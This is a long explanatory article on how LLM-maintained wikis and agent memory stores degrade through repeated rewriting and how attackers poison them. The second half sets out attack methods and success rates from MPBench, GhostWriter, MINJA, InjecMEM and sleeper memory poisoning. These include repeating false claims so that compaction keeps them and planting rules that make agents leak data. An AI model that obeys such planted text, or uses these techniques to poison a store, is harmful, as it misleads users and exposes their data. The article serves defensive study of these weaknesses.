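Some individuals use the Open Knowledge Format (OKF). Search Engine Journal's *Build An OKF Brain Like Mine!* describes its writer's personal store, which includes playbooks that an agent follows to draft client proposals. The system checks Google's documentation every day and automatically updates the matching files, so outside text enters this store, too, without the owner choosing each item. Few agents seem to read bundles on the public web. Slobodan Manić, a website consultant, built a bundle of eight files for his own site in June. In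 Search Engine Journal's *Open Knowledge Format v0.2 Adds A Trust Layer*, he writes that no AI agent reads such bundles and that the main benefit so far is that he had to spell out what his site claims.

There is little evidence from companies. PPC Land noted that Google's August post on the catalogue gave no adoption figures and named no customers. However, McVeety and Hormati (2026) write in *Introducing OKF v0.3*, a post of 18 November, that bundles in production move between organisations and that several agents edit the same text. They are well placed to know, but they are also promoting their own format.

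Version 0.3, which they announced in the same post, adds more precise conformance rules, licensing information, safer ways to move and retire pages, and skills that let programming agents read and write bundles. It still requires only `type`, so the Tarn Fixings page needs no source to qualify.

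## How far can such a store be trusted when nobody attacks it?

In one variant of the Tarn Fixings story, the supplier's PDF was correct and the manufacturer's assistant garbled it while summarising. That version has no fraudster, but the company's phone check disappears from the supplier's page all the same. Several ordinary faults can do this kind of damage:

- The model invents a detail that no source contains.
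- It drops a qualification, so that "free delivery on orders over €500" becomes "free delivery".
- A fact goes stale. The price was right in March, and nobody has given the assistant the new list.
- Two documents disagree, and the model keeps the wrong one.
- The assistant files an answer back into the wiki, and later pages rely on it as if it were a source.

Models invent the most when they have no documents to work from. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) presents about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory. Subjects mentioned in one article can get articles of their own, so an invented name may end up with a page. The project warns readers that a page is not evidence that its subject exists. Inventions are easier to catch in an LLM wiki, because its owner can compare a page with the documents behind it.

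When a stored lesson loses its qualifications, the error is harder to spot because what remains is nearly true. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that models often drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it also had to clean the object before putting it there.

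### What repeated rewriting does to a page

A page in an LLM wiki may be rewritten dozens of times, and one bad rewrite can erase most of its content. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a case of this, which they call context collapse, in *Agentic Context Engineering*. An agent that used simulated apps such as email kept a file of advice for itself, and a model rewrote the whole file at every step. At step 60 the file had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the file had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent managed without any file. This is a single case with one memory method, and a script that compares file sizes would catch such a drop.

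Slower damage is more worrying. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured it with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. They gave a model an editing task and then the reverse task, for example splitting a ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files again. A perfect editor would return the original document, so a program can score the result. They tested 19 models on ten consecutive round trips (20 edits).

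When compared with the originals after 20 edits, documents scored 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 71.5% for GPT 5.4. The average across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the only field where most models kept the document essentially intact.

Three of their further results bear directly on wikis:

- Longer documents fared worse. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Newton's 12,000-word page on Meta is longer than that.
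- File and code tools didn't help. The four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tried with a basic set of tools did about 6 points worse on average than without them.
- Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest models mostly altered it. A reader may notice a missing paragraph, but a changed number looks like any other number.

The test is harsher than most wiki maintenance because every task restructures the document. Adding one delivery date to a supplier's page should be safer. But merging was among the harder operations, and ingesting a source involves a lot of merging. Newer models may also do better, since the tested version of GPT 4o, which is 16 months older than the tested version of GPT 5.4, scored only 14.7%.

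### How long does a claim survive?

If each rewrite of a page preserves a given claim with probability 0.98, the chance that the claim survives 20 rewrites is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. This is close to the 71.5% measured for GPT 5.4, which corresponds to roughly 0.983 per edit.

The calculation assumes that the rewrites are independent and that the odds are the same each time, but a claim that has survived 19 rewrites is probably safer in the twentieth than one the model added yesterday. Laban and colleagues continued some runs to 100 edits. A constant 0.98 would have left 13% of the document by then, but GPT 5.4 still scored 58.7%. Presumably the fragile material is lost early. If half the claims were never at risk and the other half survived each rewrite with probability 0.96, the average would still start at 0.98, but 72% of the claims would survive 20 rewrites.

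Most of the damage also comes from large single losses. Round trips that lost at least 10 points caused about 80% of the total, and 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one of these within 20 edits. An owner with a hundred pages can therefore expect some to be nearly intact and others badly damaged, so reading three or four is a weak check.

Checking against the sources changes the sum, because it can put lost claims back. Say that after every rewrite a check restores half of whatever is missing. If p is the share of claims present after a check, it settles where

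p = 0.98p + 0.5(1 − 0.98p)

which gives p ≈ 0.98, however many rewrites follow. So even a mediocre check is worth a lot, provided that it doesn't miss the same claims every time or add errors of its own. A lint that only compares pages with each other is weaker. It can restore a claim only if another page still has it, and if the wrong version has spread to more pages than the right one, the lint may "correct" the right one.

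### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

An agent also tends to copy what it finds in a memory store of its past work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one classified attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong.

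Storing every run did worse than keeping a small fixed memory of examples. Accuracy was 13.0% with every run stored and 16.9% with the fixed memory on hospital records, and 32.5% and 40.5% on driving. Storing only the runs that matched the known correct answer raised accuracy to 38.9% on hospital records and 50.9% on driving, but few owners have correct answers to check against. When a language model judged which runs to keep, the hospital agent still did better than with the fixed memory, at 31.4%, but the driving agent did worse, at 37.0%.

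GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the newer work matters more. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a file of lessons after each. After ten rounds with this file, GPT-5.4 solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved 100%. The solutions were the same, so the repeated updating caused the drop.

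They then varied what an update could do, on a larger stream of puzzles:

| How GPT-5.4 updates its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw record and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

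Editing lessons in place did the most harm of any single step. Seeing the old lessons also did harm, probably because an early mistake shapes the next lesson. Deleting lessons helped. In a separate test on a simulated shop, removing one stored routine raised the agent's success rate, because the routine kept sending the agent to the next page of results when it should have bought the item.

More capable models have the same problem. When a programming agent had full control of its own memory, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended lower. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, which was still above the 40% it scored without memory. The agent was storing lessons about puzzles, and plain facts about suppliers may hold up better.

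*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tests an agent that keeps records of past runs and writes guidance from them when a task calls for it. The agent then either stores the guidance or discards it, and discarding it gave better results in all four comparisons. In a simulated household, Llama-4-Scout scored 54.7% when the guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, at 96.0% against 92.7%.

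They also describe a loop they call error reproduction. A faulty lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, the record of that run goes into memory, and the model later derives the same lesson from the record, even if the original lesson has been deleted. Their only direct evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later lessons, but the mechanism is plausible. A wiki that stores the assistant's past answers has the same weakness. If the owner corrects the Tarn Fixings page, the April table that the assistant built from it still has "email" in the supplier's row.

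### Grokipedia

Most stores of this kind are private, but Grokipedia is public. It is an encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in October 2025. The company's chatbot Grok writes and edits the articles, some of which it adapted from Wikipedia, and readers can only suggest changes.

Other companies' assistants soon began to cite Grokipedia. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* summarises tests in which the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions. Its answers cited Grokipedia nine times, and one repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness. Claude also cited Grokipedia, on subjects such as Scottish ales. ChatGPT did not cite it when asked about well-known falsehoods, such as those about the January 6 riot, but did on more obscure subjects, where a reader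 is less likely to notice a mistake.

Grokipedia appears in a small share of AI answers overall. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that the analytics company Ahrefs found it in about 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or roughly 2%. English Wikipedia appeared about 2.9 million times. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), from the public-relations trade site Everything-PR, gives a later Ahrefs count of 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. The two counts may well cover different assistants and prompts, so they don't establish a trend.

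Grokipedia also became outdated without much notice. An August 2026 post in Masnick and Moody's *Grokipedia stories* quotes a Lawfare investigation, which found that the site had stopped processing edits in April. Lawfare had suggested adding SpaceX's stock-market listing of 12 June, but other users had already suggested it, and some of their requests had been "in review" since the day after the listing. While edits were stalled, an assistant that cited the SpaceX page would have passed on outdated information about the company. Grok has since begun updating articles again, as Monakhova reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

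Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia's ability to find details in remote corners of the internet. But few other sources can confirm such details, and a wiki that stores web search results, like the one Wen and Ku built, could take them in even if nobody attacked it.

### Do human notes do any better?

Defenders of LLM wikis can fairly reply that human notes go out of date too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) includes an audit of test questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. About 75% of the questions about headquarters had out-of-date answers. For example, Wikidata still listed Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. The questions covered obscure entries, so the figure doesn't describe Wikidata as a whole, but it does show that stale pages are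 not unique to language models. A fairer comparison would have people and models maintain the same store for the same number of edits.

Their other reply is that a wiki with source links and regular checks can correct its errors, and some evidence supports this. When Ming and colleagues switched off their Error Book, which records faults and triggers repairs, answer scores fell modestly, by 0.034 to 0.040, on each of the three question-answering benchmarks. However, those benchmarks use a fixed set of documents, and Ming and colleagues leave handling stale facts to future work.

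A store's reliability depends heavily on how its entries are checked. Xiong and colleagues deleted entries that had led to poor results. When they judged the results against correct answers, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%, but when a language model was the judge, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) found a related weakness in a test on recent news. A model judge gave answers from a model with no wiki 3.97 out of 5 and answers from a regularly updated wiki 3.71, although the model without a wiki had never seen the news and was probably wrong. A checker that judges entries by how convincing they sound may therefore prefer a stale version, so it needs to compare entries with a dated source.

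Karpathy's design helps here because it keeps the original documents unchanged. After many edits to a page, its owner can have the model rewrite it from all its sources at once. GPT-5.4's lessons held up when written this way. This won't work for a filed answer if the owner no longer knows which documents it came from.

Comparing the Tarn Fixings page with the PDF would probably have caught the assistant's garbled summary. If a clerk at the supplier had made the mistake in the PDF itself, the comparison would have missed it because the page would match the PDF.

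## How does an attacker's text get into the store?

If a fraudster altered the Tarn Fixings PDF, they didn't need access to the manufacturer's wiki, because the assistant itself read the PDF and wrote the false procedure into the wiki. Some attackers have much more access, and studies of memory poisoning differ in their assumptions about how much access attackers have.

### What the attacker can do

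An attacker with the least access can only put text in a web page, an email or a file and wait for an agent to read it. They cannot see what the agent stores. Dash and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, as do *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026).

If several people share an agent and its memory, an attacker among them can ask questions that leave records in the memory which mislead the agent when it later works for someone else. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called MINJA.

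An attacker with the most access writes to the store directly, for example after stealing the password to the repository that holds a wiki. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) places AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, among those that rely on direct write access. *SMSR* (2026) gives AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate as 62.6%. That figure indicates how much harm an entry can do once planted, not how hard it is to plant.

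Attackers also differ in what they know. Torres and colleagues distinguish outsiders, who have only public information such as company websites, from employees, contractors and vendors. The second group knows colleagues' names and current projects, so they can write more convincing emails.

### Four ways an agent writes to memory

Dash and colleagues sort memory writes by what sets them off and what decides their content. They find four channels:

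- **Explicit instruction.** Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what the text specifies.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save, say, anything important. The model judges whether new material qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The context window fills up or the session ends, and the model's summary goes into memory.
- **Experience turned into procedure.** The agent notices that it has completed a new kind of task or recovered from an error, and saves the steps as a skill.

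An explicit instruction lets the attacker more or less dictate the entry. The other channels are less certain to work because the model decides what to keep, so the attacker has to supply something it will choose.

Dash and colleagues then list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two lie in the model:

1. It can't reliably separate instructions from data.
2. It loses track of which source a statement came from.

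Two lie in the prompts:

3. The rules on what to save are vague.
4. The compaction prompt doesn't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted text.

The other five lie in the surrounding software:

5. Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the save.
6. Text from every source shares one context window.
7. Outsiders can set off compaction by supplying enough text.
8. Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
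9. An agent that refines its own skills treats every step that ran without an error as validated, and builds later versions around it.

The last of these can make a poisoned skill worse with use. If a step that the attacker wrote successfully fetches a file from the wrong server, later steps may come to depend on that file.

A developer who fixes one weakness may leave other channels open. For instance, more precise rules on what to save would help with the standing policy but wouldn't stop a false claim from getting into a compaction summary.

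### Six attacks on two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases of six kinds. In each case, the agent carries out an ordinary task, such as summarising a document, with material that contains the attacker's text. A separate model then checks whether the memory holds the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. Afterwards, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the test records whether its response reflects the planted entry.

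They ran the cases on OpenClaw and on Nous Research's Hermes. In the table, "used" covers only cases where the agent had already stored the text.

| What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
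| A claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that fits the agent's policy on what to save | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task whose steps the agent turns into a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish is the product of the two rates:

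P(stored and used) = P(stored) × P(used, given stored)

On OpenClaw, this gives about 8% for the plain command and 9% for the command that waits for a "yes", although the agent stored the latter command nearly four times as often. For false facts, it gives 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap between them comes from their prompts and software. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads an entry only if it searches for it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent remember also make it easier to poison.

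These percentages are better for comparing attacks and designs than for predicting what would happen in a real office. Another model might give quite different results. For email, Slack and web browsing, the attack text also arrived in a labelled block next to the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted, so no tool had to fetch it. The warning may have lowered the rates, but a real email tool might have cut or marked the text, which the test didn't reproduce.

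### Repeating a claim until compaction keeps it

A model that compacts a long session has to select what to keep, and repetition is one sign that something matters. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a false claim. In the MPBench cases of this kind, the claim appears at least three times, in different words and spread across sections, so that no single version looks out of place. One version might be a line of policy and another a footnote.

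A careful human reader would notice that all three statements come from the same document and count them as one source. The compaction prompts that Dash and colleagues describe contain no instruction to do this. The attacker can also choose a document length that fills the window while the claim is still there. A few paragraphs are enough to reach Hermes's limit of 2,200 characters.

An attacker's claim may reach the summary even when it is buried in a long session. In *Compaction Laundering* (2026), the attacker forges an approval, for example on a troubleshooting page that a programming agent fetches while debugging. Neither the length of the conversation nor the position of the forged line affected whether the line reached the summary. The agent was more likely to act on the line when it was prominent in the summary, which suggests that repetition could help an attacker at that stage too.

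Compaction can also defeat a safeguard that works well beforehand. Some agents derive a rule from the user's request, such as "pay only this supplier", and check later payments against it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that rules derived from the summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule generator and 59% with another, even though the user had named the payee. Rules derived from the user's own words never allowed that account. The summarizing models flagged injected instructions but passed on an account number that looked like ordinary data.

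### False facts with no instruction in them

If an agent has a standing policy on what to save, the attacker's text doesn't need to include a command to save it. Dash and colleagues found that one version of OpenClaw instructed the model to save relevant or important information, which covers most of what a business document contains. The attacker therefore writes a false statement that sounds relevant. The statement may be about the world, such as a company procedure, or about the user, such as a preference. In one of their examples, a network guide describes logging in again at a website the attacker owns as standard practice.

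To reject such a sentence, the model would need a description of the real procedure to compare it with, or would at least have to check whether the document's author was in a position to know the procedure.

Torres and colleagues tested similar text in an office setting. Their attack, GhostWriter, arrives as an email or a calendar invitation. One message introduces a new colleague who handles records and asks the reader to include her in correspondence with a client. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 16 scenarios, one commanding and one polite and descriptive. They tried them on five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after each agent had built up a memory of a simulated working week.

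On average, the attack text reached the store in about 98% of trials and changed what the agent did in about 60%. The 98% is high mainly because the test software passed every incoming message to memory and most of the systems keep whatever they receive. The only systems below 100% were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite the material before saving it.

The wording of the stored text also affected whether the agent's search found it later. Torres and colleagues also planted standard prompt-injection text from an existing benchmark. The agents stored it about as often, but it affected later sessions in at most 16.7% of trials, largely because it didn't resemble the later requests and so the search didn't find it. In GhostWriter, the attacker can prepare for that search without seeing the agent's memory, by sorting a public collection of business emails by topic and then rewording the message until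 it closely matches the topic they expect the user to ask about.

The polite version worked less well when the attacker wanted the agent to exceed its limits, for example by sending an email without the user's review. The agents seemed to treat a friendly suggestion as optional.

Injected text is much harder to detect when it is descriptive than when it gives commands. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the commanding messages and 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter, a model trained to remove injections, caught none of either kind.

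Dash and colleagues tested four injection defences and found that all of them were worse at catching attacks without recognisable commands or patterns. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard, caught 84.4% of the attacks with such features but only 42.5% of those without. Overall, it caught 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. Retraining PIGuard, a much smaller detector, raised its detection rate from 38.3% to 47.7%. More training examples alone probably can't fix this weakness, since a true procedure and a false one can have the same wording.

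### Publishing a file and waiting

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't query the agent or see its replies, and must rely on a user to give the agent the right file. They tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. They didn't test Claude Code with Anthropic's own models, which could do better or worse.

Each file contained a harmless quiz question and a request to remember a rule. One rule was to invite an outside address to every new calendar event. The user asked only for the answer to the question. OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In new sessions, the rule then caused OpenClaw to leak data in 55.5% of trials and Claude Code in 81.7%.

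Claude Code's second rate is higher than its first, so the later sessions must have started with already poisoned memories. If the two rates can be multiplied, as with MPBench, roughly 41% of attacks on OpenClaw and 55% of those on Claude Code would succeed from start to finish.

The form of the file made a large difference:

| Form of the source | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
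| Plain text | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| PDF | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| Image | 54.5% | 47.5% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to treat the contents of PDFs and images as untrusted because these usually pass through a tool, while plain text goes straight into the agent's task. Phrasing also mattered on Claude Code, which stored 83.0% of rules written as if the user were speaking, compared with 54.4% of those that addressed the agent directly and 48.1% of impersonal ones. Phrasing made little difference on OpenClaw.

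The user may see nothing wrong when the rule arrives. With Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked data in only 6.4% of the sessions in which the rule arrived, but in 70.0% of later ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the calendar rule still worked in 93.3% of trials on Claude Code after five harmless tasks, although the success rate of an email rule on OpenClaw fell from 36.7% to 10.0%.

A reminder not to save instructions from outside material unless the user confirmed them helped keep rules out of the agent's memory. In the calendar tests, the storage rate for rules in PDFs fell from 83.3% to 6.7% on Claude Code and from 53.3% to zero on OpenClaw. For rules in plain text, the rates stayed high, at 84.4% on Claude Code and 66.7% on OpenClaw. The reminder also required confirmation before the agent disclosed anything because of a stored rule, but this had almost no effect.

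OpenClaw stored 73.7% of Huang and colleagues' rules but 18.3% of the plain commands in MPBench. The two studies used different models, texts and ways of delivering the texts, so neither rate applies to OpenClaw in general.

### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

In the MINJA attack, the attacker adds text to an agent's memory by asking it questions, without supplying a document. The attack targets agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it and retrieve similar records as worked examples. Dong and colleagues, who introduced MINJA, assume that all users share one memory.

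In their medical example, the attacker wants any question about patient A to return patient B's data. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation, to the effect that A's data is now filed under B.
2. The agent accepts this, repeats it in its reasoning and looks up B. It saves the question and the reasoning as a record.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent now retrieves its own earlier records and supplies the missing reasoning itself.
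4. Eventually the memory holds ordinary-looking questions about A, each with reasoning that leads to B.
5. Another user asks about A. The agent retrieves these records and copies the mistake.

By the end, the attacker's own words have mostly gone, and the agent has written the harmful part of each record.

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of the victims' questions then led to the wrong reasoning. The first rate was above 95% in every set-up, but the second ranged from 57.0% with one set of hospital records to 98.9% in a simulated shop. The main tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, but Dong and colleagues report that the attack also works on DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model.

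*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites MINJA's headline success rates as over 95% for storage and over 70% for most attacks, but criticises the original tests for largely using idealised or controlled settings. The hospital agent, for instance, started with only four harmless records, and the others started with none. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success on one hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on another hospital dataset and in the shop. *SMSR* also reports that this kind of attack is less effective when the store is already full of legitimate memories.

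The assumption that users share a memory matters more than any of these numbers. It holds for a company assistant that learns from all its staff, but not for a personal assistant with one user, unless the attacker first takes over that user's account. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their study, so their rates and MINJA's measure different threats.

### One message and a copy of the model

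*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to a single message. One part of the message is full of words about a chosen topic, such as health, so that later questions on that topic retrieve it. The other part is a short string that pushes the model towards an answer the attacker has picked. To find this string, the attacker needs a copy of the agent's model. A program uses the model's gradients to try out changes to the string until it works in many different contexts.

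On MemoryOS, a memory system running Qwen2.5-7B, the search retrieved the message for 46.5% of later questions on the topic. The whole attack worked for 35.6%, compared with 18.1% on MemGPT. Three older methods of writing the string failed every time because the message's position and the text around it kept changing.

Whether the string works depends heavily on the model. One that Tian and colleagues tuned on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion versions, but tuning on two sizes together gave success rates of 36.8% and 64.2% when the search retrieved the message. Owners who run a popular open model are more exposed, since anyone can download a copy and tune a string on it. The attack also needs the store to keep the message in its original words. Tian and colleagues leave stores that heavily rewrite their input to future work.

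### Why a stored paraphrase is harder to recognise

Rewriting incoming text can protect a store. A model that summarises InjecMEM's message would probably drop the exact string. *MemPoison* (2026) found that AgentPoison and MINJA both work less well on memory systems that extract and restate information, because the trigger words or the full chain of reasoning may be lost.

A false procedure doesn't depend on exact words, though, so summarizing it preserves its meaning while removing much of what might have made a reader suspicious. Once an assistant has stored a stranger's emailed request as "The user wants invoices copied to this address", the request looks like the user's own preference and no longer contains the phrasing that a filter might have caught.

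The owner usually can't search the store for the attacker's text, because they don't know what the attacker planted. MPBench uses a model to judge whether an entry means the same as the planted instruction, which is possible because the researchers know what they planted. An owner would have to pick it out from hundreds of entries in the same style, nearly all of them true.

Sometimes no single entry is harmful. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* describes EvoBreak, an attack in which each task and each stored experience passes inspection but combining them causes damage, so reading entries one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

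### What this means for the supplier's PDF

Huang and colleagues' rates for PDFs don't apply to the paragraph in the Tarn Fixings PDF, because that paragraph contains no command. Their reminder about saving instructions might not apply either. The nearest MPBench figures are for false facts, 8.3% on OpenClaw and 64.5% on Hermes. The purchasing assistant is probably more exposed than either, because its job is to work every supplier document into the wiki. In that respect it resembles the GhostWriter systems that save whatever they receive.

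A fraudster would need to know a little about the company, such as who supplies it and roughly how it pays. A real supplier's employee would know both. If the PDF was long enough to trigger compaction, the fraudster could make the email procedure more likely to survive by repeating it in a covering letter and a list of frequently asked questions.

Someone with a staff account could get text into the wiki without sending a document. The assistant files its answers there, as it did with the April table, so a dishonest employee might ask about payments and include a false explanation of the procedure in the question. If the assistant accepted the explanation, it could end up in the filed answer, where everyone else would read it. Someone who could edit the wiki's folder could type the false explanation in directly.

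The fraud is easiest to catch while the assistant is reading the PDF, because it is odd for a supplier to explain how its customer checks bank details. The same procedure looks normal once it is on the wiki page.

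## When does a poisoned entry change what a later agent does?

The false procedure on the Tarn Fixings page costs the manufacturer nothing until the assistant reads the page and follows it. Let w be the chance that the system writes the attacker's text to the store, r the chance that a later conversation retrieves the entry once the store holds it, and a the chance that the agent acts on the entry once it is in the context window. For one later conversation, the chance of harm is

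w × r × a

With the invented values w = 0.95, r = 0.30 and a = 0.70, this comes to about 0.20.

Most users have more than one later conversation, though, and the entry stays in the store. The write happens only once, so the chance that at least one of ten conversations goes wrong is

w × (1 − (1 − r × a)¹⁰) = 0.95 × (1 − 0.79¹⁰) ≈ 0.86

An attack that looks unreliable in a single follow-up test could therefore work on most of its victims before long.

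This assumes that the ten conversations are independent, but they may well not be, because people tend to return to the same subjects. Suppose that three users in ten work on the subject of the entry and retrieve it every time, while the other seven never do. The average r is still 0.30, and the attack's success rate in one conversation is still 20%. But over ten conversations the attack works on only about 29% of users, because the rest never retrieve the entry. If the agent also reacts to a given entry the same way every time, the figure stays at 20% however long people keep using it. Real stores probably fall somewhere in between, so the rate measured in one follow-up session doesn't reliably predict the rate over a month of use.

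### A false memory about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three stages for an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page or a shared file. Text added to the document leads the assistant to save a made-up fact about the user, such as a favourite brand or a rule about where to send exported files. The attacker can't see the memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

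The researchers wanted one wording that would work with any document and any false memory. They had a model propose versions and review the failures, and tried each version on a small model that was not one of the six in the final test. That test used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, with documents from 15 sources, including court cases, patents, company filings and emails. The memory was meant to change what the assistant says in 500 of the pairs, and what an agent does with its tools, such as altering a figure in a report, in the other 200.

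The later stages tested 400 of these memories in new sessions that did not include the original document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory and half were not. The action tests ran in simulated workspaces built with OpenClaw. A language model judged whether the assistant's behaviour reflected the false memory, and its verdicts on actions matched those of human annotators 97.5% of the time.

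The table gives how often the model stored the memory when it decided for itself what to save, and how often it used that memory for related requests once it was in the context window.

| Model | Stored: memories about answers | Stored: memories about actions | Used in answers | Used in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
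| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The last column is the source of the paper's headline claim that poisoned memories led to the intended actions in 60% to 89% of evaluations. The paper's introduction calls this range a retrieval rate, but it measures how often the agent took the intended action after retrieving a poisoned memory, and only for related requests.

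Whether the request was related to the false memory made more difference than the choice of model. A separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the false memory was in context for an unrelated request, it affected at most 6% of conversations and 17% of agent tasks. Multiplying the rates for GPT-5.5's actions gives about a 69% chance that the false memory affects them after one related request, and about 14% after ten unrelated ones. An attacker therefore gains more from guessing what the user will ask about than from waiting for many conversations.

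Pulipaka and colleagues think models use these memories because they look like helpful context. If the memory contains an invented health condition, the model tends to treat it as a real constraint and adjust its advice to fit. The answer still seems to serve the user, who may have no reason to look into it.

The storage rates depend heavily on the software around the model. In some products, a separate program decides what to remember. The researchers' version of this program saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so the false claim had to appear in the answer before it could be stored. With this program, the storage rate on GPT-5.5 fell to 75.0% for memories about answers and 46.5% for those about actions. The rate also fell when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the prompts and document layout of the Claude or Gemini assistants. The 99.8% rate therefore applies to GPT-5.5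 in one set-up, which the researchers partly reconstructed from leaked prompts.

They also tried a subset of the successful attacks on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, the results show that they carry over to real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

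Telling GPT-5.5 not to save memories from outside documents helped very little, and it still stored 94.6% of the memories about answers. Instructions refined by an automatic optimiser cut this to 1.2%. Tuning the attack against those instructions raised the rate to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a false memory about actions in 60% of related tasks, but an attack would rarely have reached that stage because the model stored only 6.5% of such memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages on standardised entries, which they obtained by asking each model directly to save the false memory. When a model refused, they used another model's wording. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it means Claude was tested on some entries it had declined to write. Claude also often told the user about the suspicious text, whereas the other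 models mostly ignored it without comment.

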